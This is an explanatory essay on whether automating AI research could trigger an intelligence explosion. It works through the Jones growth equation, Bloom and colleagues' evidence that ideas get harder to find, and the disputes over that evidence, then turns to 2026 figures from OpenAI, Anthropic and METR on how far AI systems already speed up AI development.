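# Returns to AI Research Effort and the Limits of Intelligence Growth

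## The two questions and how they are connected

Until a few years ago, people did nearly all artificial intelligence (AI) research, which is the work of designing, training and testing AI systems. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and the leading companies hope to automate the rest of the research. If they succeed, the size of a company's research workforce will depend more on how many computer chips it has than on whom it can hire. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at roughly today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

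Experts disagree about how much a million AI systems working as researchers would speed up AI progress. Some expect these systems to find improvements that let the same chips run more and better AI researchers, which would then find further improvements. Others expect an initial burst, after which progress slows because new discoveries become harder to find. Experts also disagree about whether this process could take AI far beyond the most capable humans or only to a ceiling a little above them. The first question, how fast progress would go, is mostly a matter of economics and measurement, while the second, how far it could go, is a matter of philosophy, evolution and physics.

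METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the AI company Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Jack Clark expects progress to speed up further in the coming years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote with Marina Favaro, also describes a future in which today's exponential trends flatten into S-curves, though Clark and Favaro think this unlikely.

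### Good's argument

The classic form of the idea comes from the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make.

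Good's argument depends on two assumptions he did not state. Each machine must improve on the last quickly enough for progress to accelerate, and much better machines must be possible. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) single out his word "unquestionably" for this reason in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their models, whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find and whether a scarce input limits progress.

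The present debate starts from less capable AI than Good's machine, which would beat every human at every intellectual task. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from AI systems that could replace any remote researcher at a leading AI company. These systems don't need to be smarter than the people they replace, because a company can run so many of them.

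### Where AI progress comes from

AI systems improve because developers buy more computing power ("compute"), chipmakers build chips that provide more computation for the same money, and researchers find better software. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, shows the effect of more compute. It was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, but it could hold a conversation and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text.

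Software covers nearly everything else: the structure of the neural network, the training algorithm, the choice of data, later fine-tuning, and the "scaffolding" of programs that lets a model use tools or work alongside other models. Software progress can improve efficiency, so that a new system needs less compute to do what an old one did, or capability, so that a new system does things better or does things the old one could not. In practice the two overlap, because a developer who finds a way to train with less compute can either keep the saving or use it to train a larger system, which may have new abilities.

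Researchers combine hardware and software in one quantity, effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Suppose a developer with 10,000 chips finds a training method that reaches the same result with a third of the computation. Its chips can now do what previously took 30,000, so its effective compute has tripled. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measures software efficiency by how much less training compute a model needs to reach a given capability.

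AI could in principle speed up all of this, chips included. The debate centres on software because software has the shortest delays. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, compare the times:

- Training a new leading model takes about three months, and fine-tuning an existing one takes much less.
- A better chip technology takes many months to have its effect, because factories have to adopt it and then produce a new stock of chips.
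- A new chip factory takes years to build.

Software research is also entirely digital, and AI companies have better data on their own workflows than anyone else, so they will probably automate their own work before chip design or construction. An improved system can then contribute to the research almost immediately.

That is why much of the literature studies an artificial case in which software improves and the stock of chips stays fixed. If AI progress keeps accelerating under those conditions, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Companies will keep buying chips, but holding the stock fixed shows whether the process could run without new ones. If it could, a shortage of chip factories would not stop it.

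Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, expresses the amount of AI labour as the compute devoted to research multiplied by the efficiency of the AI. If an improvement halves the computation needed for a day of AI research, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, who then look for the next improvement. Capability gains instead let each researcher get more done, while the number of researchers stays the same. Chan and colleagues' simplest model treats a gain of either kind as an equal increase in the effective number of researchers. They call this assumption potentially questionable for capability gains, since even a vast number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Ord makes the related point that models tracking only efficiency really describe a labour explosion, in which the number of researchers grows but none of them becomes cleverer.

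### What "returns" means

Hardly anybody in this debate believes that AI researchers get more productive as their field matures, but the word "returns" suggests that one side does, which causes much confusion. People find the easy improvements first, so the remaining ones take more work, which economists call the fishing-out effect. Those who are optimistic about the speed of progress claim that total research effort, meaning all the research work that people and AI systems do per unit of time, could grow faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

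Suppose a company needs 1,000 researchers working for a year to find one improvement in AI software, and the next improvement will take 2,000 researcher-years, so each researcher is half as productive as before. If the first improvement lets the company run 3,000 researchers on the same chips, the second arrives in eight months, so progress speeds up despite the fall in productivity. If the first improvement raises the workforce only to 1,500, the second takes sixteen months, so progress slows.

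Economists measure this balance by the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI research is fully automated and there is no other bottleneck, progress accelerates as long as r is above 1.

### Linear, exponential and faster

"Acceleration" also needs a careful definition. In linear growth a quantity gains the same amount every year. In exponential growth it gains the same percentage every year, and in faster-than-exponential growth the percentage keeps rising. The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and reach 2 after two years, and lists how many years from the start each takes to reach higher levels.

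| Level reached | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 14 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 30 | 8 | 3.75 |
| 32 | 62 | 10 | 3.875 |

The columns differ in how long each doubling takes. Under linear growth, each doubling takes longer than the last (two years, then four, then eight). Under exponential growth, every doubling takes two years. In the last column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. An exponential trend is therefore not accelerating in the sense that matters here, even if it looks steep on a chart. AI progress that doubled some measure every year would be growing at a steady rate.

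The last column follows an example that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. AI researchers work on speeding up the computers they run on, so every doubling of speed halves the time to the next. The doublings take two years, one year, half a year and so on, which adds up to four years, at which point the speed in the model becomes infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The model stops matching reality at some earlier point, though it may describe a large stretch of the growth well before then. Growth can also be faster than any exponential and still be finite at every date.

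Cunningham and colleagues apply the same test to AI progress. They ask how its percentage growth rate changes as the technology improves, with outside inputs such as human labour and chips held constant. If the rate falls, progress fizzles out. If it stays constant, growth is exponential, and if it rises, the result is what they call self-sustaining acceleration. The rate can rise at first and fall later, so acceleration need not last.

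### Three claims that people run together

Three different claims often travel under the one name of an intelligence explosion:

- The speed-up claim: a large one-time increase in the number of researchers makes AI progress faster, even if each researcher adds less than before.
- The acceleration claim: the improvements that AI researchers make enlarge the AI workforce enough to keep progress accelerating.
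- The headroom claim: there is enough room above the human level for a speed-up or an acceleration to matter. (Headroom is the distance between a given AI system and the relevant ceiling.)

The speed-up claim can be true when the acceleration claim is false. Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI software doubles in quality every 12 months while people do the research, and that automation cuts the next doubling to 3 months. After that, the chips stay fixed and only better software can add to the workforce. If difficulty grows slightly faster than the workforce, each doubling might take 20 percent longer than the last: 3 months, then 3.6, then 4.3. Progress slows once automation is complete, yet five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, take about 22 months instead of 60. If the workforce grows slightly faster than difficulty and each doubling takes 20 percent less time than the last,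 the same five doublings would take about 10 months, and progress would still be accelerating.

Whether the slowing case counts as an intelligence explosion depends on the definition. For Davidson and colleagues it could, since they require only that the feedback make AI progress very fast. Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and mostly use "self-sustaining acceleration" instead. Definitions of "recursive self-improvement" vary too. METR (2026) notes that some people use it for any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement, and others only for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth or fully autonomous development, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether it is happening.

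Headroom limits both of the other claims. If the software in the example could improve only fourfold before hitting a ceiling, the accelerating process would reach it in a little over five months and the slowing one in under seven, a difference that would hardly matter. If the software could improve a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, the accelerating process would need a little over 13 months and the slowing one six and a half years.

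A limit on how capable an AI system can be need not limit how efficiently it can run. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if capabilities met a hard ceiling, the efficiency of algorithms could still go on accelerating. A company could then run more and more automated researchers on its chips, all stuck at the same level of skill.

Progress can be slow even when there is plenty of room for improvement. In the slowing case, the first thousandfold improvement takes six and a half years, and the next takes another forty, if there is room for it.

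## Why ideas get harder to find

Economists have tried to measure how much harder research gets as a field advances, mostly in fields much older than AI. The best-known attempt, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), compared the pace of improvement with the number of researchers for computer chips, crops, drugs, listed companies and the US economy as a whole. In almost every case, the number of researchers rose steeply while the pace of improvement held steady or fell.

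### Measuring research productivity

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. Suppose 1,000 people work on raising crop yields, and yields rise 2 percent a year. If yields still rise 2 percent a year two decades later, but 4,000 people now work on them, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its original level.

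This definition counts percentage gains, not absolute ones. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 transistors on a chip is one doubling, and so is going from 2 billion to 4 billion, which adds a million times as many. A chip engineer today can therefore add far more transistors than one in 1971 and still count as less productive.

Few statistics count the people who work on, say, soybean yields, so Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. A company that spends $100 million when such a worker costs $100,000 has 1,000 effective researchers. More people go to college than before, so the average graduate may be less talented. If so, the wage of an equally able graduate has risen faster than the data show, and the method overstates the growth in researchers. In their online appendix (2019), they therefore repeat the calculations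 with a wage that rises one percentage point a year faster. This takes one point off every yearly decline in research productivity, and most of the declines are still large. The table gives these more cautious figures.

| Case | Period | Yearly change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% |
| Chip density (Moore's Law) | 1971–2014 | −5.8% |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −8.9% or −5.2% |
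| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −6.3% or −3.4% |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −5.1% or −2.3% |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −2.4% or +2.3% |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2015 | −2.5% |
| Listed companies, by sales | three decades | −10.1% |
| Listed companies, by sales per worker | three decades | −3.4% |

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues found that this doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers from the research spending of more than 35 multinational companies. They counted all the spending of specialists such as Intel, but scaled the spending of conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba by the share of their patents that concern semiconductors. In an alternative count, they scaled every company's spending this way.

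The first figure for crops counts only research on better seeds, and the second adds research on protecting crops from pests and disease. Yields of all four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, but research spending grew faster. The exception is cotton, whose researchers became more productive on the broader count.

Progress in drugs is harder to measure because a count of new drugs doesn't show how much good each one does, as Bloom and colleagues acknowledge. They count new molecular entities, which are drugs based on a compound that is not a version of an already approved one. Research effort rose ninefold from 1970 to 2014. Research productivity had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, then recovered to about a fifth of its 1970 level.

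### The Jones equation

Charles Jones, one of the four researchers behind these estimates, had proposed the standard model of the effect 25 years earlier. Until then, leading growth models followed the economist Paul Romer, who in 1990 had made the growth rate of technology proportional to the number of researchers. Twice as many researchers should then mean twice the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the history of industrialised economies contradicts this, and he modified Romer's model. In the notation of this debate, his equation is:

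dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, such as the efficiency of AI software, and dA/dt is how much it rises per unit of time.
- L is the number of researchers at work.
- δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ (lambda) is the stepping-on-toes effect. At 1, twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work. Below 1, some of the extra work is lost to duplication and coordination.
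- β (beta) is the fishing-out effect. At 0, the next percentage gain is as easy as the last. The higher β is, the faster such gains get harder as technology advances.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ · L^λ / A^β, which rises with the number of researchers and falls as the level of technology increases.

Suppose 100 researchers improve a technology by 10 percent a year, and their employer hires another 100. Growth rises to 20 percent if λ is 1, but only to about 14 percent if λ is 0.5. One reason for the smaller gain is that rival companies run parallel projects in a race for the same patent. Another may be that companies repeat each other's failures, as in a suggestion by the economists Ufuk Akcigit and Qingmin Liu, mentioned by Bloom and colleagues, that drug companies increasingly pursue dead ends others have already explored.

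The table shows how growth changes if the technology doubles while the number of researchers stays at 100 and λ is 1. It also shows how many researchers it would take to bring growth back to 10 percent.

| β | Growth with 100 researchers after A doubles | Researchers needed for 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 |
| 0.2 | 8.7% | 115 |
| 1 | 5% | 200 |
| 3 | 1.25% | 800 |

When β is between 0 and 1, past discoveries still help, so each researcher adds more in absolute terms than earlier researchers did, but not enough to keep the percentage gain constant. At exactly 1, each researcher adds the same absolute amount every year. Above 1, that amount shrinks. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) puts β at about 3 for the US economy as a whole if λ is 1.

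The term "fishing-out" suggests that ideas get harder to find because people have already found the easy ones, but there is at least one other mechanism. New researchers first have to learn what earlier ones discovered. In 2009, the economist Benjamin Jones found that as knowledge grows, inventors are older when they make their first invention and work in larger teams.

### Why steady progress takes more and more researchers

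For technology to grow at a constant rate, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so the number of researchers has to grow β/λ times as fast as the technology. With a β of 3 and no duplication, 2 percent growth a year requires 6 percent more researchers every year, which doubles their number about every 12 years. If the number of researchers stays flat, technology still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year. With β and λ both at 1, a constant number of researchers produces linear growth.

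Jones concludes that long-run growth in the economy as a whole depends on population growth, because people are the ultimate source of researchers. He attributes only about a fifth of US growth since 1950 to population growth, and most of the rest to better education, better allocation of talent and a rising share of people in research. None of these three can increase forever. He names AI that can replace human researchers as one way to sustain growth without a growing population, because the supply of researchers would then no longer depend on the number of people.

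The fall in research productivity is a poor guide to β. Research productivity fell roughly 6 percent a year for both soybeans (on the narrower count) and chips, but chip density grew about 35 percent a year while soybean yields grew little more than 1 percent. β is therefore 5.5 for soybeans and 0.2 for chips. Each doubling of soybean yields required about 45 times as many researchers, while each doubling of chip density required only 15 percent more. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, and 15 percent more researchers each time compounds to the 18-fold increase in researchers.

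These estimates all assume that λ is 1. Data on steady growth determine only the ratio of λ to β, which is the returns to research effort, r. If λ were 0.5, the same data would imply half the β and the same r. So a low r can come from a field that is running out of easy ideas, from researchers who get in each other's way, or from both.

### Have ideas really got harder to find?

Two groups of economists have recently used confidential company data from the US Census Bureau to dispute that the US is running short of ideas. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, object that Bloom and colleagues observe only growth in the economy-wide data and assume that ideas translate into it one for one. If something else holds growth back, such as regulation or weak competition, researchers will look less productive even if they find ideas as easily as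 before.

Fort and colleagues separate the two steps. They link patents, their measure of ideas, to nearly all private US companies with employees from 1977 to 2021. Earlier work relied heavily on manufacturers and listed companies, which produce a shrinking share of US inventions. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents, those that differ most from earlier patents and resemble later ones, fell from 73 percent to 12 percent. Government surveys of research spending also over-represent large manufacturers, so Fort and colleagues add broader measures of research input, such as the payrolls of research labs and of professional and management offices.

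They then test four meanings of "harder to find":

- Patents per dollar of research, after inflation, rose. Among listed companies alone, simple patent counts per dollar fell, but counts that adjust for quality rose there too.
- When a company raised its research spending by 10 percent, its patents went up by about 2.6 percent at the start of the period and 4.8 percent by 2016.
- After they controlled for research input, average patenting declined significantly in only two of 18 versions of the analysis.
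- The link between growth in a company's patents and growth in its sales per worker did not weaken. It was strongest in the later years.

Fort and colleagues do not claim that the extra spending caused the extra patents, and they note that companies keep many inventions secret. Patented ideas could be getting easier to find while unpatented ones, which may matter more for growth, get harder.

Fort and colleagues' choice of deflator does not explain the disagreement. They adjust research spending for consumer prices, while Bloom and colleagues adjust it for skilled workers' wages, which normally rise faster. Measured research input therefore grows faster under Fort and colleagues' method, which makes rising productivity harder to find.

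The two sides disagree partly because they measure different things. Fort and colleagues divide the number of new ideas by research input, while Bloom and colleagues divide percentage growth by it. In the Jones equation, these two ratios can move in opposite directions. With a β of 0.5 and a λ of 1, when the stock of ideas doubles, each researcher finds about 41 percent more new ideas but contributes about 29 percent less to percentage growth. Rising patents per dollar are therefore hard to reconcile with a β of 3, but they fit a β between 0 and 1, the range that contains the estimate for Moore's Law.

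If Fort and colleagues are right, the slowdown in growth needs another explanation. They find that factors common to all companies reduced growth after 2002, regardless of each company's own ideas. One possibility they raise is that companies now benefit less from each other's ideas. That would partly restore the original worry, because an idea that helps fewer companies adds less to the economy. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

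Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, offer a different explanation for slower productivity growth in US manufacturing. They find that the returns to research spending rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. Rivals' research also became more effective, so each company's past research loses its value sooner. If a company spends $100 million a year on research and its accumulated research loses 15 percent of its value each year, the stock levels off at about $670 million. If the loss is 25 percent, the stock levels off at $400 million. Ando and colleagues argue that each dollar of research achieves more than before, but companies build up less research capital, which slows productivity growth.

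### What the dispute changes for AI

The dispute weakens one argument for expecting AI progress to stall, which uses the economy-wide β of 3 as a first estimate of how quickly AI research will get harder. That estimate is already weak because β varies so much between technologies, and it is weaker still if much of the economy-wide β reflects regulation, competition or ideas that spread badly.

Changes in market structure or a weak economy have little effect on the evidence on Moore's Law, because Bloom and colleagues measured chip density directly instead of inferring it from economic growth. Researchers likewise measure the efficiency of AI software by the compute it saves, which these factors don't distort the way they distort growth figures. A rival's better model can quickly make an older one commercially obsolete, but the older model's training methods still work, and researchers can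 build on them.

### AI as a research field

AI research has grown quickly. The paper that introduced GPT-2 in 2019 had six authors, the GPT-3 paper a year later had 31, and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 credits more than 200 people. The number of AI papers published each year more than doubled between 2013 and 2023. Bloom and colleagues similarly measured research effort on cancer and heart disease by the number of scientific papers about them.

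All of these are rough measures. Companies now credit contributors more generously, and many people on the GPT-4 list worked on infrastructure or safety testing. Paper counts miss most of what companies do in secret and stop tracking human effort once AI systems help write the papers. Still, research effort clearly multiplied.

Over most of this period, software efficiency improved at a roughly steady exponential rate while research effort multiplied. This is evidence of diminishing returns, because each researcher must have contributed less to the growth rate. If β were 0 and λ were 1, a field with ten times as many researchers would progress ten times as fast.

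How much less depends on how quickly the effort grew. The table shows three imaginary fields that start with 100 researchers and double their software efficiency every year for six years.

| Staff doubles every | Staff after six years | Progress per researcher, compared with the start | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 800 | 1/8 | 2 |
| 1 year | 6,400 | 1/64 | 1 |
| 6 months | 409,600 | 1/4,096 | 0.5 |

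Researchers become much less productive in all three fields, but only in the first is r above 1, the threshold for accelerating progress.

AI companies also gave their researchers far more compute over the same years, so total research effort probably grew faster than headcount. That would make the true returns lower than estimates based on headcount alone.

An opposite bias can make ideas look harder to find than they are. When a field expands quickly, it may have to hire less able people. Fort and colleagues cite work by Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in which this lowers average research productivity for a time, even though ideas are no harder to find. A company that runs more copies of its best AI researcher would not have this problem, but the copies might duplicate each other's work more than people do, since they are likely to come up with the same ideas.

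Progress may no longer be steady. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. This doesn't necessarily mean that ideas have stopped getting harder to find, because research effort has also jumped as AI systems do a growing share of the work. If β is above 0 and λ is at most 1, the Jones equation implies that Anthropic's total research effort must have more than doubled to produce that speed-up.

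## What a sudden increase in the number of researchers would do

People still direct the research at Anthropic and use AI systems mainly as assistants, as METR found in the investigation that The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes. If AI systems could do the research without those people, a company could expand its workforce as fast as it could start new copies of a model. The speed-up claim, that such a jump would by itself make AI progress much faster, rests on three premises:

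- AI systems can do the work of AI researchers.
- The chips that train such a system can afterwards run a huge number of copies of it.
- More research effort makes progress faster, even if researchers duplicate some of each other's work.

### How many copies the same chips could run

Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, because training processes a vast body of text and a running copy processes only what it reads and writes. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion words in 100 days, or about 1.2 million words per second. Each word takes roughly three times as much computation in training as in use, because the training algorithm also computes how to adjust the model. Once training ends, the same chips could process about 3.5 million words per second, enough to run 350,000 copies that each write ten words per second.

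Forethought likewise estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies at about that speed, and expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. The number rises because larger models are also trained on more text. Very roughly, the best use of a hundred times the training compute is a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text. Each copy then needs ten times as much computing power to run, but the developer has a hundred times as much, so it can run ten times as many copies.

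Chan and colleagues instead count researchers using tokens, the words or pieces of words that AI models read and write. OpenAI alone has enough inference compute, the computing power for running trained models, to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. Chan and colleagues take a day of research to be 500,000 tokens, the average that models wrote in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

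This is the number of copies that could be working, not a measure of how much they would get done. A model that writes 500,000 tokens in eight hours has not necessarily done an expert's day of work. The figure also includes all of OpenAI's inference compute, much of which serves customers. If the company kept a tenth of it for research, the central estimate would be 2 million.

Chan and colleagues also assume that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's. Forethought considers a case where they cost far more, because the first systems to match human experts need thousands of seconds to produce what an expert produces in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, about as many as a leading company already has. The case is plausible because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do much better with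 more computing power per task.

Such a penalty would probably shrink quickly. Chan and colleagues cite price data showing that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because hardware became cheaper. At those rates, a thousandfold penalty would disappear in about one to just over three years. The workforce would still become enormous, but over many months rather than all at once.

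### A thousandfold jump without feedback

A developer with 2,000 human researchers that ran 2 million expert-level copies, the low end of Chan and colleagues' range, would raise its research effort about a thousandfold. The Jones equation gives the effect on the pace of progress. This example assumes that AI software has been doubling every six months (Forethought's estimate of the recent pace), that λ, the stepping-on-toes effect, is 0.5, and that β, the fishing-out effect, is 1. To leave out feedback, it also assumes that effort jumps once and then stays the same, so the company never uses its better software to run more researchers.

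On the first day, progress becomes about 32 times as fast, since the square root of 1,000 is about 32. With β at 1 and a fixed workforce, growth is linear, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The first five take about 8, 17, 33, 67 and 133 days. After a little over eight months, the software is 32 times as good as it was at the start and ideas are 32 times as hard to find, so progress is back to its old pace and continues to slow.

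By the end of the first year, the software has improved about 45-fold, which would have taken two years and nine months at the old pace. In the second year, it improves by less than one further doubling, which is less than half the yearly pace before automation.

The comparison understates the AI researchers' effect in one respect, because the old pace of one doubling every six months depended on a human workforce that kept growing. If the company had frozen that workforce, the software in this example would have improved only about 2.4-fold in the year.

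The result depends heavily on λ and β. The table shows how many years of progress at the old pace a company would make in the first year after a thousandfold increase in effort.

| λ | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.75 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 9.4 | 5.2 | 2.9 |

The company makes more than nine years of progress in one year with the most favourable values, but with the least favourable, a thousand times as many researchers only keep it on its old trend.

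Progress rises much more slowly than the size of the increase in effort. With λ at 0.5 and β at 1, a tenfold increase in effort brings 1.2 years of progress in the first year, a thousandfold increase brings 2.7, and a millionfold increase brings 5.2. A tenfold error in the number of AI copies therefore changes the estimate by less than a year of progress, while raising λ from 0.5 to 1 nearly doubles the estimate.

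Forethought guesses that automation might cut the doubling time from six months to one or two, a speed-up of three to six times. If research effort rose a thousandfold, this would correspond to a λ of only about 0.16 to 0.26, so the guess already allows for progress speeding up by much less than effort grows.

A company could reduce those losses by running fewer, faster copies. Suppose that for every former researcher it can run either 1,000 copies or 100 copies that each think ten times as fast. Speed causes no duplication, since a researcher who works ten times as fast does ten days' work in one. With λ at 0.5, the faster copies make progress 100 times as fast (a factor of 10 from speed and 10 from numbers), compared with 32 times for the slower ones. The first year then brings 3.6 years of progress instead of 2.7. The advantage applies only to thinking, because a week-long experiment on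 the chips still takes a week however fast the researcher is.

### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), do a similar calculation for technology at large, asking how much research effort would have to grow to fit a century of progress into ten years. For the economy as a whole, they use a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, which Bloom and colleagues also used in a variant of their estimates. The number of researchers grows about 4 percent a year, which with these values improves technology about 1.25 percent a year.

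Making progress ten times as fast requires an immediate 21.5-fold increase in effort, because 21.5 to the power of 0.75 is 10. Ideas then get harder to find ten times as fast as before, so effort has to grow 40 percent a year instead of 4 to hold the new pace. Over ten years, effort grows a further 29-fold, for a total increase of about 620-fold. If effort rises steadily instead of jumping at the start, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that it has to double roughly every year, or increase about a thousandfold over the decade.

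They think AI could supply far more than that. Their conservative scenario covers the ten years after AI systems first match the combined research effort of all human researchers. It includes no software feedback loop and no further growth in training compute, but each year algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient and inference compute doubles. Research effort then grows about fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold over the decade, and their model yields roughly three centuries of progress.

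The weak point is the assumption that λ stays at 0.75 when the workforce is ten million times as large. MacAskill and Moorhouse test this with a variant they credit to Phil Trammell, in which the rate of progress rises with the logarithm of research effort, so every tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. They set λ to 0.75 at today's level of effort and, for simplicity, leave out the fishing-out effect. Ten million times the effort then raises technological growth from 1.5 to 19.6 percent a year, which is 13 times as fast. Under the original equation, growth would at first be about 180,000 times as fast, before slowing as ideas became harder to find.

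Thirteen is still more than ten, but MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case is no longer clear, especially once the fishing-out effect is included again. The same change also slows progress in the software example. If λ is 0.5 at the start and returns are logarithmic from there, the thousandfold jump makes progress about 4.5 times as fast instead of 32 times, and the first year brings only 1.4 years of progress.

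Nobody has data that would settle which curve is right at this scale. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested these equations against growth rates of a few percent a year. They add that the equations let infinite labour produce infinite progress in a finite time, which can't be right, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that a forecast needs to cover both how fast technology increases the supply of research effort and how fast it improves people's ability to use so much effort at once. Better ways of dividing up work could raise λ over time, but the standard models treat it as a constant.

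### Whether AI systems can do the research

AI systems can do a large part of AI research, but people still have to direct it. Evidence from 2026 shows that AI systems are handling more tasks, and longer ones. Companies also use words like "autonomous" and "intern" in ways that are easy to misread.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains some of the most detailed figures from inside a company. OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Before June, they had run for fewer hours than people worked. The median user among the researchers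 consumed more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices.

Running time is a poor measure of how much the agents accomplished, so OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether they succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them and whether a person had intervened. A person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

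In a September 2026 guest post on Noah Smith's blog *Noahpinion*, the futurist Ramez Naam examined OpenAI's charts more closely. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without help 86 percent of the time. Fully automated research would require them to complete many such tasks in sequence. If each step has an 86 percent chance of success, and the agent can't notice and fix its own mistakes, it completes ten steps in a row only 22 percent of the time.

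Naam contrasts this with METR's benchmark of coding tasks, on which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80 percent of the time at tasks that take people three hours. In OpenAI's own research, agents reached 80 percent only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Naam grants that the tasks differ. The models also differ, and a researcher who steps in may have changed their mind rather than seen the agent fail. But real requests are vaguer than benchmark problems, so some gap is to be expected.

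How much the gap matters depends on how fast it closes. Chan and colleagues report that, on METR's measure, the length of task that AI systems can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the length of real research tasks they can complete grew as quickly, a twelvefold gap would amount to a delay of about 11 months. The evidence for such growth is mixed. OpenAI found that success rates generally rose between January and July, but Naam notes that the July results were close to the average for the whole period.

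Anthropic's figures look more impressive but are harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues report that the share of its research and development that AI systems completed "autonomously", meaning with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Yet Naam reads a graph from Anthropic as showing that AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 percent of research tasks and completes none autonomously. Both could be true if the graph separates work under high-level supervision from work with no human involvement. People still chose the goals and checked the results for the 26 percent, so that figure doesn't measure how much research would continue without them.

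METR's outside investigation gives the best picture of the combined effect of this help. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put the true speed-up at Anthropic between 1.3 and 3 times, with 2 as its best estimate, and attributed about 80 percent of it to the use of AI. METR warned that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. The public version also lacks most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic removed it partly to avoid giving other companies a roadmap for going faster, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement carried by ETV Bharat. He accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check.

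Even a doubling was more than some specialists had expected. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, mentions objections from other readers that the redactions leave too little evidence to judge the finding and that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

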